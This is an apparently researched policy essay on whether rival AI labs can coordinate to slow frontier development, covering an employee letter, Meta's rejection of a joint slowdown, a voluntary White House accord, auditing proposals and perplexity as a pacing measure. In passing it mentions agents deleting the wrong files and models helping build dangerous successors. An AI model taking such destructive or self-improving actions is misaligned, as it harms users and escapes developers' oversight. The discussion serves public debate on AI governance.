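The employees' letter shows that people at rival labs can agree while their companies compete. A copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July has 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic's signatories were roughly a tenth of its staff. They included Amodei, and OpenAI's included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Barak, Leike, Coxon and Evan Hubinger also signed.

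Nearly a quarter of the letter's signatories stayed anonymous, even though some of their bosses signed by name. The signatories asked the US government for tools to slow AI down, so signing did not commit any lab to slowing down. Still, the letter shows that people who publicly criticise each other's employers had concluded that they shared a problem.

Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, was near the top of the list. Seven weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that every lab can and should train its models at a safe pace without waiting for others. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to improve its security and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". He added that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that "other labs can just do this too".

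Zuckerberg also predicted that "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". If customers reward safety that strongly, competition alone will produce it, and the racing model's assumption that precautions put a lab at a disadvantage is wrong. Competition may fix faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. It is less likely to produce precautions against a model helping to build a dangerous successor, because customers would see little benefit from them until it was too late. Refusing was also easier for Zuckerberg because, by his own account, Meta was spending most of its computing power on products and not on self-improving AI.

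The White House accord is the main joint safeguard the companies have agreed to since then. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public. The accord didn't produce a common standard, since Anthropic and OpenAI later negotiated different terms with their evaluators. Gallagher suggests copying financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. A lab could not then satisfy its auditor by choosing easy questions.

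In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other technology companies jointly urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, as Mowshowitz reported. Agreeing was easy because weak encryption threatens them all and none of them had to delay a model. They had not otherwise slowed down much. OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but GPT-6.2 Astra was already available to subscribers.

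OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time, and suggested it as a way to measure and pace progress at the frontier. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Labs that agreed to slow down would need a measure like this to check that their rivals were slowing down too. But in a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Without an agreement to slow down, each lab would mainly learn from these figures how far behind it was.
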